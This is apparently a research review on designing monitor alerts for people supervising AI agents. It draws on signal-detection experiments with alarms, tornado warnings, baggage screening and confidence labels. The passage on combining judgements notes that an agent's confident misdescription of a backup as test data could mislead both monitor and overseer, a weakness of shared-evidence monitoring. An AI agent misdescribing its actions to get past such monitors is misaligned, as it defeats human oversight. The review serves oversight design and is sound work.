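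An alarm that flags fewer faults can lead people to catch more of them if they answer more of its alerts. The sensitive alarm flagged about 29 of the 30 faulty containers, but people in the 2014 experiment answered only 38 of its 68 alerts, or 56%. Since they couldn't tell true alerts from false ones, they would have caught about 56% of the 29 faults, which is 16. The strict alarm flagged only 23 faults, but people who answer every alert catch all 23.

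The table extends this estimate to all four displays. The first three rows use response counts from the 2014 experiment, and the fourth uses the strict alarm from the later one. The calculation assumes that people responded equally often to true and false alerts of the same colour.

| Display | Alerts answered | Faulty containers repaired, of 30 | Good containers repaired, of 70 | d′ of person and alarm together |
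|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive alarm | 38 of 68 | 16 | 22 | 0.6 |
| Three levels | 28 of 68 | 17 | 11 | 1.2 |
| Four levels | 29 of 68 | 20 | 9 | 1.6 |
| Strict alarm | 34 of 34 | 23 | 11 | 1.7 |

Every row uses the same monitor, with a d′ of 1.7. People with the strict alarm keep all of that sensitivity because they add no guesses of their own, while people with the sensitive alarm lose almost two thirds of it. By this estimate, people with the sensitive alarm make about 36 wrong decisions per 100 containers, compared with 30 if they ignored every alert.

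The estimate ranks the displays in the same order as the joint sensitivity that Zirk and colleagues measured, although their three-level display was not significantly better than the sensitive alarm. The estimate also suggests that four levels should have saved about four faults compared with the sensitive alarm in the 2014 experiment. With only about 15 people per group, Wiczorek and colleagues could easily have missed a difference of that size.

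The advantage of the strict alarm depends on how often people answer the sensitive one. The number of faults caught is the number flagged multiplied by the share of alerts answered, so the two alarms break even when

$$29 \times \text{share answered} = 23,$$

which happens at a share of 79%. Below that, the strict alarm catches more. The 56% in the 2014 experiment is well below the line, and so is the figure of about 70% from an earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey, though there the gap would have been only about three faults.

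### Where the case for strictness weakens

These experiments penalized students equally for a missed fault and a needless repair. That is a poor model of a server where a needless intervention pauses the agent for a few minutes and a missed fault destroys a customer database. An overseer who answered every alert would miss one fault and make 39 needless repairs with the sensitive alarm, but miss seven faults and make 11 needless repairs with the strict one. The sensitive alarm therefore catches six more faults but adds 28 needless repairs, which is worthwhile whenever a missed fault is more than about five times as harmful as a needless repair, as it surely is when the fault would destroy a database.

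So the strict alarm makes up for its users' habit, and someone without that habit would do better with the sensitive one. People might also answer more alerts when they could lose much more from a miss. Neither plant experiment can show whether they would, because the losses were equal in both and amounted to a few cents.

Wickens and Colcombe reached the opposite conclusion from Zirk and colleagues. Student pilots kept a cursor on target while watching a traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. The pilots detected these aircraft more accurately and tracked the target better with a more sensitive alert, which gave four false alarms for every miss, than with one that made both errors equally often. Wickens and Colcombe therefore saw good reason to tolerate false alarms, since alerts prone to misses appeared to harm performance. They also found no benefit from a third alert level.

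The two results are easier to reconcile when we compare how often the alerts were true. More than half of the aircraft in the pilots' experiment were real conflicts, so even the sensitive alert was true about 72% of the time, slightly more often than the *strict* alarm in the chemical plant (69%). The pilots therefore had little reason to stop believing it. They could also see the traffic themselves and so correct for some of the alert's errors.

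Together, the experiments suggest that the share of true alerts matters more than how strict the alarm is. Manzey and colleagues found that responses jumped markedly when the share of true alerts rose from 50% to 70%. In the plant, switching from the sensitive to the strict alarm raised that share from 43% to 69%, which covers nearly all of that range.

Making most alerts true is much harder when dangers are rare. On the company server, the middle threshold caught 90 of 100 dangerous actions, but only 1.8% of its alerts were true. If the scores follow the same bell curves as before, a threshold high enough to make 70% of alerts true would catch only about 20 of the 100, with about nine false alarms. An overseer who answered all of those alerts would stop 20 dangerous actions. To stop more with the middle threshold, they would have to answer more than 23% of its 5,085 alerts. The students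 whose alarms were true only 10% of the time answered about 16%, so the strict threshold might still stop more dangerous actions, but the other 80 would pass without any alert.

Zirk and colleagues highly doubt that developers will build an alarm designed to miss more events, because the developers could be held responsible for any event it fails to flag. They therefore recommend a four-level display as a compromise. It still signals every weak suspicion, so it doesn't expose developers to blame in the same way, and people respond to it much as they do to the strict alarm. The compromise is uncomfortable, because a yellow alert that nearly everyone ignores does more to protect the developer from blame than to keep the plant safe.

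They make an exception for medicine, where a patient's condition often worsens gradually, so a strict threshold delays the alarm but doesn't prevent it. The same exception could apply when an agent struggles with a task for many steps, but not when it issues a single destructive command.

### More levels

Four levels beat three in some experiments, but two studies found no significant further gain from adding more. In *The more the better?*, Balaud and Manzey (2015) gave 48 people displays with three, four or five levels. People with four or five levels made a higher share of correct decisions than people with three, but five levels brought no significant gain over four. In an older experiment by Shurtleff (1991), summarised by Zirk and colleagues, people decided whether shapes were friends or foes with help from a display of two, four, six or eight levels. The four-level and eight-level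 displays significantly beat the binary one, but the six-level display did not. The three graded displays did not differ significantly from one another.

That pattern suggests that most of the gain comes from having one dividing line in a useful place. Each further line seems to add little, rather than finer grading bringing a steady benefit. Theory offers a simple reason to expect this. When the overseer can only act or not act, and the stakes are always the same, a single threshold at the right score gives the best possible decisions. Extra levels add nothing this overseer can use, and they create several more places to draw the line wrongly.

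*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) suggests that extra levels can even do harm. In the experiment, graduate students searched X-ray images of baggage for knives, guns and other forbidden items, which were present in 30% of the images. An automatic aid marked each image either as "Danger" or "Safe", or on a four-level scale that added "Warning" and "Possible safe". The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

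When the aid was 70% or 80% accurate, the two displays led to similar results. At 90%, students with the binary display reached a d′ of about 2.8, slightly above the aid's 2.56. With the four-level display, the same students reached only 1.87, so they would have done better by always following the aid. Zhou suggests that the uncertain messages caused stress and confusion when the aid was nearly always right.

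Each group had only six people, however, so one or two who misunderstood a message could have produced much of this gap. Zhou also recruited 21 students and analysed 18, but explains only one of the three exclusions. The drop is surprisingly large, too, because at that level of accuracy the two added messages would have appeared on only about 16 of every 100 images. Zhou recommends graded alarms for less reliable aids, but at 70% the graded display was not significantly better than the binary one. The study is too weak to decide between the two displays, but it is a reason to test a graded display before replacing a good binary alarm with it. The students could also inspect the images themselves, unlike an overseer who has only the signal.

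### Tornado warnings and continuous scales

The theoretical argument for a single threshold fails when the stakes change from case to case. If acting costs C and prevents a loss of L, it pays to act when the probability of the loss is above

$$p^* = \frac{C}{L}.$$

Suppose pausing the agent takes five minutes. If the agent might destroy a scratch file that takes half an hour to rebuild, the overseer should pause it when the probability of that loss is at least 17%. For a database that takes 500 hours to rebuild, the threshold is 0.017%, or one chance in 6,000. No single probability threshold suits both, but a single threshold could work for a risk estimate that combines the probability of a loss with its size. The monitor can only calculate that estimate if it has the value of each item. When only the overseer knows those values, they need to see the probability itself, because a display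 with two or three colours may not show whether it is above the threshold for the item at risk.

The closest evidence on giving people that probability comes from tornado forecasting. The US National Weather Service draws a polygon on the map and warns everyone inside it, although the danger varies a good deal across that area. Researchers have tested maps that show this variation. Like the students in the plant, readers of these maps usually can't check the danger for themselves.

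Miran, Ling and colleagues, in *Effect of Providing the Uncertainty Information about a Tornado Occurrence*, showed 50 people in Akron, Ohio, 84 maps with a marked location and asked what they would do there. Some maps had a plain polygon, and others had a path divided into five coloured bands, each covering 20 percentage points of probability. In the 80% to 100% band, almost 96% of people said they would take shelter immediately, compared with about 76% at the corresponding places in the polygon. In the 60% to 80% band, the figures were 77% and 47%.

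In the outer bands, people who saw the polygon instead tended to be slightly more concerned, although most of these differences were not significant. The graded map thus made responses more varied, raising them where the danger was high but not everywhere. Miran and colleagues had told everyone where the tornado was and how long it would take to arrive, so people with the polygon had a fair idea of the urgency. In practice they might know less, and the graded map might then help more. However, the answers are only stated intentions from people in a region with few tornadoes, and saying you would take shelter is easier than doing it.

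*Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment* (Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that included a finer scale than five bands. In it, 489 students faced 40 simulated storms, each with seven forecast updates. Some students saw the official categories, a "watch" when tornadoes are possible and a "warning" when one is imminent. Others saw a percentage, such as a 30% chance, and others saw a colour code. Students spent points on shelter and lost 1,500 points if a tornado struck while they were unprotected.

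Students who saw percentages understood the danger best, made the best decisions and trusted the forecasts most. One possible reason is that they could compare the chance of a tornado with the level at which sheltering became worthwhile. Students lost 303 points if they sheltered at the first update, so sheltering then was worthwhile when the chance exceeded about 20%. Students who saw only the word "warning" had to guess whether it did. The percentages stayed useful even though they changed up to seven times per storm, which eases a worry about displays that keep updating. But an agent's risk estimate may change hundreds of times in an afternoon, which is much harder to follow.

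*The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* (Qin, Joslyn and colleagues, 2024) compared the plain polygon with five ways of showing probabilities, two with colour and three with numbers alone. In both of its experiments, showing probabilities improved understanding and increased trust. When people get no probabilities, they seem to supply their own. *The effect of warning design on subjective risk estimates* (Klockow and McPherson, 2014), a study of 5,564 members of the US public, found that people read uncertainty into yes-or-no maps according to how far they were from the storm. An overseer with a binary alarm might likewise estimate the risk from whatever clues are available, and discount a red alert because the folder has an ordinary-sounding name.

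This evidence supports giving people more than a yes or a no. It does not show that a continuous scale works better than four or five well-chosen levels, because none of these experiments compared the two for an otherwise identical forecast. The experiments also used probabilities that were much higher, and further apart, than the near-zero readings a calibrated gauge on the company server would usually show.

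When people choose their own threshold for acting, their choices differ widely. In *People's thresholds of decision-making against a tornado threat* (Miran, Ling and colleagues, 2019), 109 students watched tornado paths move across a map on their phones and marked when they would take protective action. About 12% acted before any coloured band had reached them, when the map still showed no chance of their being hit. Almost half had acted before the band above 20% arrived, and around 88% before the band above 40%. The rest waited longer or did not act.

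This spread may be reasonable for households, since a family with a cellar can safely wait longer than one in a mobile home. But when people take turns supervising the same agent, a reading of 25% would lead one to pause it and another to keep watching. The agent's chance of deleting the backups would then depend partly on who was on shift. A team that chooses a continuous display still needs to agree on a threshold, or one for each kind of folder, and mark it on the scale.

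## How overseers combine the signal with their own check

If the engineer has ten minutes instead of five seconds, they can look through the files in "db_old" and find out whether it is a backup. The warning is then one of two pieces of evidence, and how useful it is depends on how well people combine it with what they see for themselves.

Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, gave 60 people a version of the simulated chemical plant that Manzey and colleagues also used. Half had a binary alarm. The other half had a three-level display, which raised the same 68 alerts per 100 containers but showed 16 of them in red and 52 in amber. Half of each group could also click a button to inspect the container. This showed a picture with 15 green marks if the container was good and 16 if it was faulty, so anyone who counted correctly knew which it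 was.

| Alert | Without the button: repaired | With the button: repaired unseen | With the button: inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary alarm | 70% | 1% | 92% |
| Red | 99% | 63% | 37% |
| Amber | 31% | 1% | 92% |

The button nearly eliminated the cry-wolf effect. People who had it checked almost every binary alarm, even though many were false, and made far fewer mistakes than people without it, who had to guess. The staged display led to fewer wrong decisions than the binary alarm when people had no button, but the two displays did equally well when they had one.

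The staged display still saved some work. At these rates, people using it made about 54 inspections per 100 containers, compared with about 63 for people with the binary alarm. But they also repaired about ten red containers without inspecting them, and roughly one of those was good. People with the staged display also completed more of the supply orders that made up their other task, whether or not they had the button. Wiczorek and Manzey conclude that checking slowed the ordering only for people with the binary alarm, but that difference was far from statistically significant in their test.

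Selective checking may also distort what people think of a display. Among those who could inspect containers, trust in the binary alarm rose slightly during the session, while trust in the staged display fell. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that trust in the staged display fell because people mostly inspected its amber alerts, which were usually false.

### The best possible combination

The picture in the plant settled the question. An engineer who reads an agent's log gets a second uncertain judgement, with a d′ of its own. Suppose that d′ is 1.5, which means being right 77% of the time if half the cases are dangerous. The aid has a d′ of 2.95 and is right 93% of the time. If the two make their errors independently, and the aid shows its full score instead of just a verdict, the best possible combination has a sensitivity of

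$$d'_{\text{team}} = \sqrt{(d'_{\text{person}})^2 + (d'_{\text{aid}})^2}.$$

The squares come from how the best rule weights the two judgements. When each judgement is on a scale where chance variation has a standard deviation of 1, the average dangerous case lies d′ above the average safe one. The rule multiplies each reading by its own d′ and adds the results. On the combined scale, the averages for dangerous and safe cases are 1.5² + 2.95² apart, and the standard deviation is the square root of that sum. Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives a combined d′ of √(1.5² + 2.95²), or about 3.3.

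An aid that gives only a yes or a no throws away part of its information, because a score just over the threshold and one far above it produce the same alert. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives an approximation, from Meyer and Kuchar (2021), for the best use of such an aid:

$$d'_{\text{team}} \approx \sqrt{(d'_{\text{person}})^2 + (d'_{\text{aid}})^2 - 0.3\, d'_{\text{person}}\, d'_{\text{aid}}}$$

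It assumes that the designer has set the aid's threshold at the level that helps the pair most. In the example, the last term subtracts 1.33 from a sum of 10.95, which lowers the result to 3.1.

| Who decides | d′ | Correct decisions, if half the cases are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 1.5 | 77% |
| Aid alone | 2.95 | 93% |
| Person making the best use of a binary aid | 3.1 | 94% |
| Person making the best use of a graded aid | 3.3 | 95% |

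So grading could add at most about one correct decision in 100 here. The person's own judgement adds little more, since the aid is already right 93% of the time. Accuracy in this example depends mainly on whether the person relies on the aid.

### How far people fall short

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured how close people come to these limits. In three experiments, with 40, 37 and 36 participants, people judged whether blue or orange dots were more common in an image. The task was hard because the split was about 52 to 48. Each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that showed its answer just before the image appeared. Everyone knew that the aid was right 93% of the time, and learned after each image whether their own answer was correct.

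The aid displayed a strength rating with its verdict in the first and third experiments, for example "Orange 2.14", and only the verdict in the second. Participants in the third experiment also gained points for correct answers and lost points for errors.

People were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% with the aid, but they would have done better by copying the aid's verdict on every image. Averaged over the three experiments, their sensitivity (d′) with the aid was 0.69 below the best possible with a binary aid and 1.00 below the best possible with a graded one. Showing the ratings made no visible difference. The aid raised d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 in the two experiments with ratings and by 0.55 in the one without.

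The ratings were worth using. Given how Bartlett and McCarley generated them, a verdict with a rating of 2.14 was more than 99% likely to be right, and one with a rating of 0.3 only about 71% likely. About 14% of the images would have had ratings below 0.5, and those images would have accounted for about two thirds of the aid's errors. Someone who judged those images themselves and followed the aid on the rest could have been right almost 96% of the time.

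One explanation is that participants did not know what 2.14 meant, since the instructions said only that the aid was more likely to be correct when its rating was higher. *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019) therefore tested other formats with the same task and an equally reliable aid. Two experiments compared the raw value with a confidence rating and with a likelihood ratio, which states how many times more probable the evidence is under one answer than under the other. A third expressed the confidence in words, with or without a spatial display. Performance was similar in every format and again far from ideal.

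Difficulty with the arithmetic is not a convincing explanation either. The ideal rule gives more weight to the better judge, but a plain average of the two judgements would have come within about 0.1 of the ideal d′. Bartlett and McCarley suspect that people ignored the ratings to save effort. Showing the verdict after the image would probably not have helped, because people depend on an aid to a similar degree in either order, according to earlier evidence they cite.

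People may combine judgements more easily with another person than with an automated aid. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) reports that people working with an aid were substantially less efficient than pairs of people working together.

*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) found that people searching luggage, a more realistic task, fell much further short of the ideal than people judging dots. Experience may not help people use an aid. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, a diagnostic aid improved detection among novices but made no measurable difference to certified screeners, who were much better to begin with. The difference in benefit between the two groups narrowly missed statistical significance, so the evidence that experts gain less is only suggestive.

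### Why people overrule a good aid too often

Someone who inspects an uncertain case needs a cutoff, or criterion, for how suspicious it must look before they call it dangerous. When a good aid gives an alert, they should lower the cutoff and call the case dangerous unless it looks very safe. If the aid gives no alert, they should raise the cutoff and call the case safe unless it looks very dangerous. They should move the cutoff further for a better aid.

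Bartlett and McCarley's participants moved their decision thresholds in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. The table shows how much this shortfall would reduce the performance of a person with a d′ of 2, close to the participants' level, over 1,000 verdicts from an aid that is right 93% of the time. It assumes that half the cases are dangerous and that both kinds of error are equally bad.

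| Person's cutoff | Verdicts overruled | Aid's errors corrected | New errors introduced | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't move | 207 | 59 | 148 | 84% |
| Moves as far as the participants' did on average | 101 | 47 | 54 | 92% |
| Moves as far as it should | 37 | 27 | 10 | 95% |
| Moves so far that the person never overrules | 0 | 0 | 0 | 93% |

A person who moves the cutoff too little corrects more of the aid's errors than the ideal user does, which may make their vigilance feel worthwhile, but they introduce even more errors of their own. The participants actually achieved about 90%, lower than the 92% in the table, perhaps because the average includes people who barely moved their cutoff.

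The same results could also arise if people follow the aid outright on some cases and ignore it on others, however strong their own evidence is. Statistical models of the two strategies fitted Bartlett and McCarley's data almost equally well, but the second model required the share of disagreements in which people deferred to the aid to range from none to all. Bartlett and McCarley preferred the explanation based on small shifts because it implied more consistent behaviour.

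Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, tested the two explanations. Participants decided whether a signal was present from numerical readings, which were easier to tell apart for some groups than for others. The best-fitting model was a mixture in which people shift their cutoff too little on some cases and either defer to the aid or don't on others. Telling overseers how far to trust an alert might correct too small a shift, but it can't provide the benefit of a second opinion on cases where they no longer form their own judgment.

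*Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2020) compared aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better aids improved people's performance and the worst did not. Yet people came closest to making the best possible use of the aid when they had the worst one, because a nearly useless aid is best mostly ignored. Someone who is right 84% of the time alone could reach about 85%, 91% and 97% respectively by making the best use of the three aids. Ignoring the worst aid would therefore barely lower their accuracy, while ignoring the best would lower it by more than 12 percentage points.

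*Leaving money on the table* (2025) extended this finding with 127 people. Participants fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which are the conditions in which an overseer most needs help. A team that improves its monitor should therefore expect only part of the improvement to carry over to overseers' decisions, unless the overseers also change how they respond to the monitor.

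### Records that are readable but long

Graded signals helped people who had only the display to go on, but didn't help people judging dots. When alerts are the only evidence, only their colour distinguishes them. In the dot task, people saw the image on every trial without extra effort, so the rating could add less. That may also be why the student pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's study, who could see the traffic, gained nothing from a third alert level.

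Whether an aid tends toward false alarms or misses may also matter less when overseers can check for themselves. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (Bartlett, 2018) found no evidence that false alarms from a 95%-reliable aid harmed performance more than misses did in simulated baggage screening. The case for a strict alarm, which gives fewer false alarms but more misses, is therefore weaker for these overseers than for those who can't check.

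Someone supervising an AI agent is usually between these two situations. They can read the agent's record, but it may contain hundreds of steps and they have other work to do, so they investigate only some alerts. When they do, they have two uncertain judgements to combine, as in the dot task, but for the other alerts they have only the display.

Manzey and colleagues tested how people decide which alarms to check in three further experiments on the simulated plant. In the first, 80 students could verify any alarm in about eight seconds. When only 10% of alarms were true, they checked nearly all of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. When 90% were true, they made the right decision only 87% of the time, because they repaired many containers without checking. Checking took time from the students' other task, and in the groups where at most half of the alarms were true, students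 completed about a fifth fewer orders than similar groups who couldn't check.

Lengthening the check from eight seconds to about 14 had little effect. Only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of their alarms. Giving another 60 students a third task had a larger effect, even though the check again took eight seconds. When 10% of alarms were true, students ignored most of them, and three of the 12 students in that group ignored more than 90%. Students with three tasks also checked the green light less often. When it was right 93% of the time, they checked only 9% of green lights, compared with about 40% for students with two tasks.

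Perceived risk also affects how often people check. Wiczorek and Meyer found in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* that when people thought the risk was high, a system prone to false alarms led them to check more often, whether or not it had sounded an alarm.

In principle, grading should be most useful to an overseer who has time to check some alerts but not all. The monitor on the company server raises about ten alerts a day, of which roughly one is red. Suppose the engineer takes ten minutes to read the record behind an alert, can always tell from it whether the action was dangerous, and has an hour a day, which is enough for six records. With a binary alarm, the engineer can only pick six at random, and over 100,000 actions would find about 53 of the 90 dangerous actions that the monitor flags. If the engineer read the red alerts first, and then as many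 amber ones as time allowed, they would find about 78. With an hour and three quarters a day, they could read every record, and the colours would not affect how many dangerous actions they found.

It is uncertain whether people would use the colours this way. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, found that a staged alarm had no advantage over a binary one when checking was more burdensome. In the 2014 experiment, people used red as a reason to skip the check. That was sensible in the plant, where 88% of red alerts were true. On the server, only about one red alert in nine is true, so an engineer with the same habit would stop the agent needlessly about eight times out of nine. The display must therefore make clear whether red means "stop the agent" or "read this first".

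The engineer should still take the alert's colour into account when reading the record. The odds of danger are about 22 times higher after a red alert than after an amber one. A reader with a d′ of 1.5 should therefore shift their cutoff by about two standard deviations between the two colours, however bad one kind of error is compared with the other. The same slightly odd command could justify stopping the agent after a red alert but not after an amber one. If overseers shift their cutoff only half as far as they should, as people did in the dot experiments, they will be too lenient with red alerts, too strict with amber ones, or both.

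The combination formula also overestimates how much an overseer gains when they read the same material as the monitor, because it assumes that their errors are independent. CURA, for example, reads the agent's screenshots and written reasoning, and the engineer would read the same material. If the agent confidently describes a backup as leftover test data, the description could mislead both of them. Two equally good judges who always make the same mistakes gain nothing by combining their judgements. Opening "db_old" gives the engineer evidence that may not be in the log, and it may take less time than reading forty steps of the agent's reasoning.

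## Numbers, words, bars and coloured text

An engineer who opens the alert about "db_old" may see "90%" beside it. That figure could be the share of dangerous actions that the monitor catches, the share of all its verdicts that are right, or the chance that this alert is true. On the company server, these are 90%, 95% and 1.8% respectively. The engineer needs the third to judge what is likely to be in the folder.

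### Which probability to show

Du and colleagues, at the University of Michigan, tested which of these figures helps people most. Sixty students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while an automatic detector searched photographs from simulated drones for a person. The detector either announced "Danger" or stayed silent. Participants could switch to the photographs to check for themselves, but they couldn't see the circle while they did. Each student completed 50 ten-second trials with a weaker detector and 50 with a stronger one.

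A line of text on the screen described the detector's performance. One group saw its overall accuracy. Another saw its predictive values, which are the chance that an alert is true and the chance that silence is right. The third saw its hit rate and its correct rejection rate, the share of safe cases in which it stays silent. These figures come from the same four counts but can lie far apart, especially when danger is rare:

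| What the percentage measures | Weaker drone detector | Monitor on the company server |
|---|---|---|
| All verdicts that are right | 74% | 95% |
| Alerts that are true | 54% | 1.8% |
| Silences that are right | 92% | 99.99% |
| Dangerous cases that raise an alert | 87% | 90% |
| Safe cases that raise none | 69% | 95% |

The choice of figure mainly changed what people did when the detector was silent. The table shows how often they then neither looked at the photographs nor reported a threat, and how many points they earned per trial, out of a possible 15.

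| Figure shown | Accepted silence, weaker detector | Accepted silence, stronger detector | Points, weaker | Points, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 47% | 80% | 10.6 | 12.2 |
| Predictive values | 84% | 91% | 11.0 | 12.2 |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 38% | 60% | 9.9 | 11.4 |

The three groups were about equally good at finding threats and trusted the detector about equally. People who saw hit rates lost points on the joystick task because they kept leaving it to check photographs in which the detector had correctly found no threat. Showing people the right figure therefore saved their attention but did not help them find more threats.

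Du and colleagues treat 92% as the ideal rate of accepting the weaker detector's silence, because the detector was right 92% of the time when it was silent. That is probability matching, which also made people less accurate in the chemical plant. Checking a silent trial could gain at most 0.4 points on average (8% of the five points for detection), while the joystick task was worth up to ten points, so it was probably best never to check silent trials.

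Showing overall accuracy led to about as many total points as showing the predictive values, but threats appeared in 30% of the Michigan trials, and the result is unlikely to carry over to rare dangers. On the company server, where one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a monitor that never raised an alert would be right 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the real monitor. Showing overall accuracy there would make the useless monitor look better than the real one.

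The predictive value of silence can also mislead when danger is rare. Because 99.9% of the server's actions are safe to begin with, a monitor whose silence is right 99.99% of the time lowers the risk from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500 when it stays silent. An overseer who sees both risks can judge how much reassurance the silence provides.

The most useful figure to show with an alert is the chance that this particular action is dangerous. If the monitor can't estimate that, the next best is the share of past alerts of the same colour that were true. On the server, that share is one in nine for red and one in 170 for amber. Du and colleagues showed every figure as a percentage, so they did not test counts such as "one in nine", although they cite earlier work in which people reasoned more accurately with counts.

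### What readers take a percentage to mean

A correct percentage doesn't help much if readers disagree about what it measures. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users of AI chatbots, aged 16 to 29, about labels such as "85% confidence". Some took the figure as the probability that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during a single interview.

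The last of these readings is the most dangerous for oversight, because overseers who hold it treat an estimate as a reason not to check. A designer can rule it out by stating which event the number refers to. "15% chance that this folder is a backup" is harder to misread than "confidence 85%", and it also makes clear that the number doesn't measure how much harm a deletion would do.

Most of the eight preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence", because numbers seemed more exact. A larger experiment by the same researchers gave percentages no such advantage. They showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and it came with no indicator or with one of five kinds:

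- a "high" or "low" confidence label
- the same label in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of the sources
- icons of the sources together with a sentence that sounded confident or doubtful

People rated their trust in the chatbot slightly higher on a five-point scale when they saw a confidence label than when they saw a percentage, a difference of 0.13 standard deviations. If one person from each group rated the chatbot, the one who saw the label would give the higher rating about 54% of the time, barely above chance. The effect of the indicators disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct.

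A more worrying result is that the level of confidence shown had little effect on how accurate people thought the answers were. Across the four indicators that expressed confidence, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Even when the display showed low confidence, the average reader leaned towards thinking the answer accurate. An overseer who responded to a risk gauge in this way would hardly distinguish a safe reading from a dangerous one.

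The experiment can't show whether a good confidence estimate helps, because Warren and colleagues attached high and low confidence to both right and wrong answers. Their indicators carried no information about correctness. Participants also made no decisions and had nothing at stake. Lower trust in percentages isn't necessarily bad, because many of the answers shown were wrong.

Percentages helped the students in the tornado experiment by Gulacsik and colleagues, who could compare them with the probability above which taking shelter was worthwhile. In the dot-judging experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, where participants had no such threshold, the format made almost no difference. A number is probably most useful when the reader knows which value should change what they do. On the server, "2% chance that this command deletes a backup" is more useful beside "pause above 0.02%", which is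 roughly the break-even point for a database that would take 500 hours to rebuild.

### Likely, very likely, almost certain

Words avoid false precision, since "likely" doesn't imply that the writer can tell 71% from 73%. But the reader has to guess what probability the writer meant, and a language model's words may not match how often it is right.

In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected from earlier psychological studies the probabilities that people attach to 115 such phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. They then fitted a value to each phrase that language models used in their answers, choosing the values that best predicted which answers were right. The table shows some results for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on science questions.

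| Phrase | Average human reading | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

A reader who takes "very likely" literally expects the answer to be right 85% of the time, but the model's record supports only 36%. On that record, "I think" would be a stronger endorsement than "very likely". Because the phrases are also out of order, a reader can't correct for this by discounting everything the model writes equally.

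The exact values deserve little weight. A value of zero for "likely" can't sensibly mean that every answer with that word was wrong. All the values that Duan and colleagues print for GPT-4o are also multiples of 1/31, which suggests a rescaled ranking or some other coarse scale rather than measured frequencies. The results on school mathematics problems are stronger evidence for the mismatch. Human readings of the phrases predicted GPT-4o's errors with an AUROC of 0.41, which is worse than guessing, so wrong answers tended to come with the more confident phrases. Refitting the phrases to the model's own record raised the AUROC to about 0.6.

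Human averages also hide disagreement among readers. Warren and colleagues cite earlier research in which people differed widely over what "very confident" means. Small changes in wording matter too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier study in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on a model's wrong answers more than "there is an uncertainty, but..." did.

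If a team wants words on its display, the monitor's software should use a fixed key to convert a calibrated estimate into a word, and show the number beside it. The agent's own "very likely" shouldn't be used as the label, because it is part of the evidence the overseer has to judge.

### Bars and colours

Bars and colours take less reading than numbers or words, but it isn't clear that they convey uncertainty better. *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2018) reviews research in which graphical displays of uncertainty worked about as well as verbal or numerical ones.

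An ordinary bar from 0% to 100% can make rare dangers look harmless. A 2% chance of losing the database fills only one fiftieth of the bar, even though that risk is more than 100 times the level at which the engineer should pause the agent. Marking the threshold would not solve this, because 0.02% and 2% would be almost at the same point on the bar. The bar could instead give each tenfold increase in risk the same length, so that the step from 0.01% to 0.1% takes up as much room as the step from 1% to 10%. Overseers would need training to read this scale, because a half-full bar would no longer mean 50%.

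The position of a display may matter as much as its form. Du and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson in which people used an imperfect aid to tell friendly soldiers from hostile ones. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the aid's reliability with the target's identity than when it showed the two separately. For an AI agent, this favours marking a delete command itself over showing a gauge in the corner of the screen.

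Kunze and colleagues tested which visual features people naturally read as a scale. They asked 46 drivers to sort three pictures of a road by urgency. The pictures differed in one feature, such as the colour or size of markings laid over the scene, and each driver did this for eleven features. Half of the drivers saw markings about the car's steering, and the other half saw markings about its speed.

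A score of 1 means everyone put the pictures in the same order. A score near 0.5 usually means people saw a scale but split evenly over which end was urgent.

| Feature that varied | Steering markings | Speed markings |
|---|---|---|
| Hue (blue, purple, red) | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Saturation | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Lightness | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Flashing rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Transparency | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Orientation | 0.81 | 0.88 |
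| Size | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Speed of movement | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Position | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Sharpness of edges | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Coarseness of texture | 0.75 | 0.52 |

Hue ranked first for both kinds of marking, and people also liked it best. Kunze and colleagues recommend colour and animation, but saturation and lightness did better on average than either form of animation. Movement worked well for steering but much less well for speed, so a feature that works on one display may not work on another.

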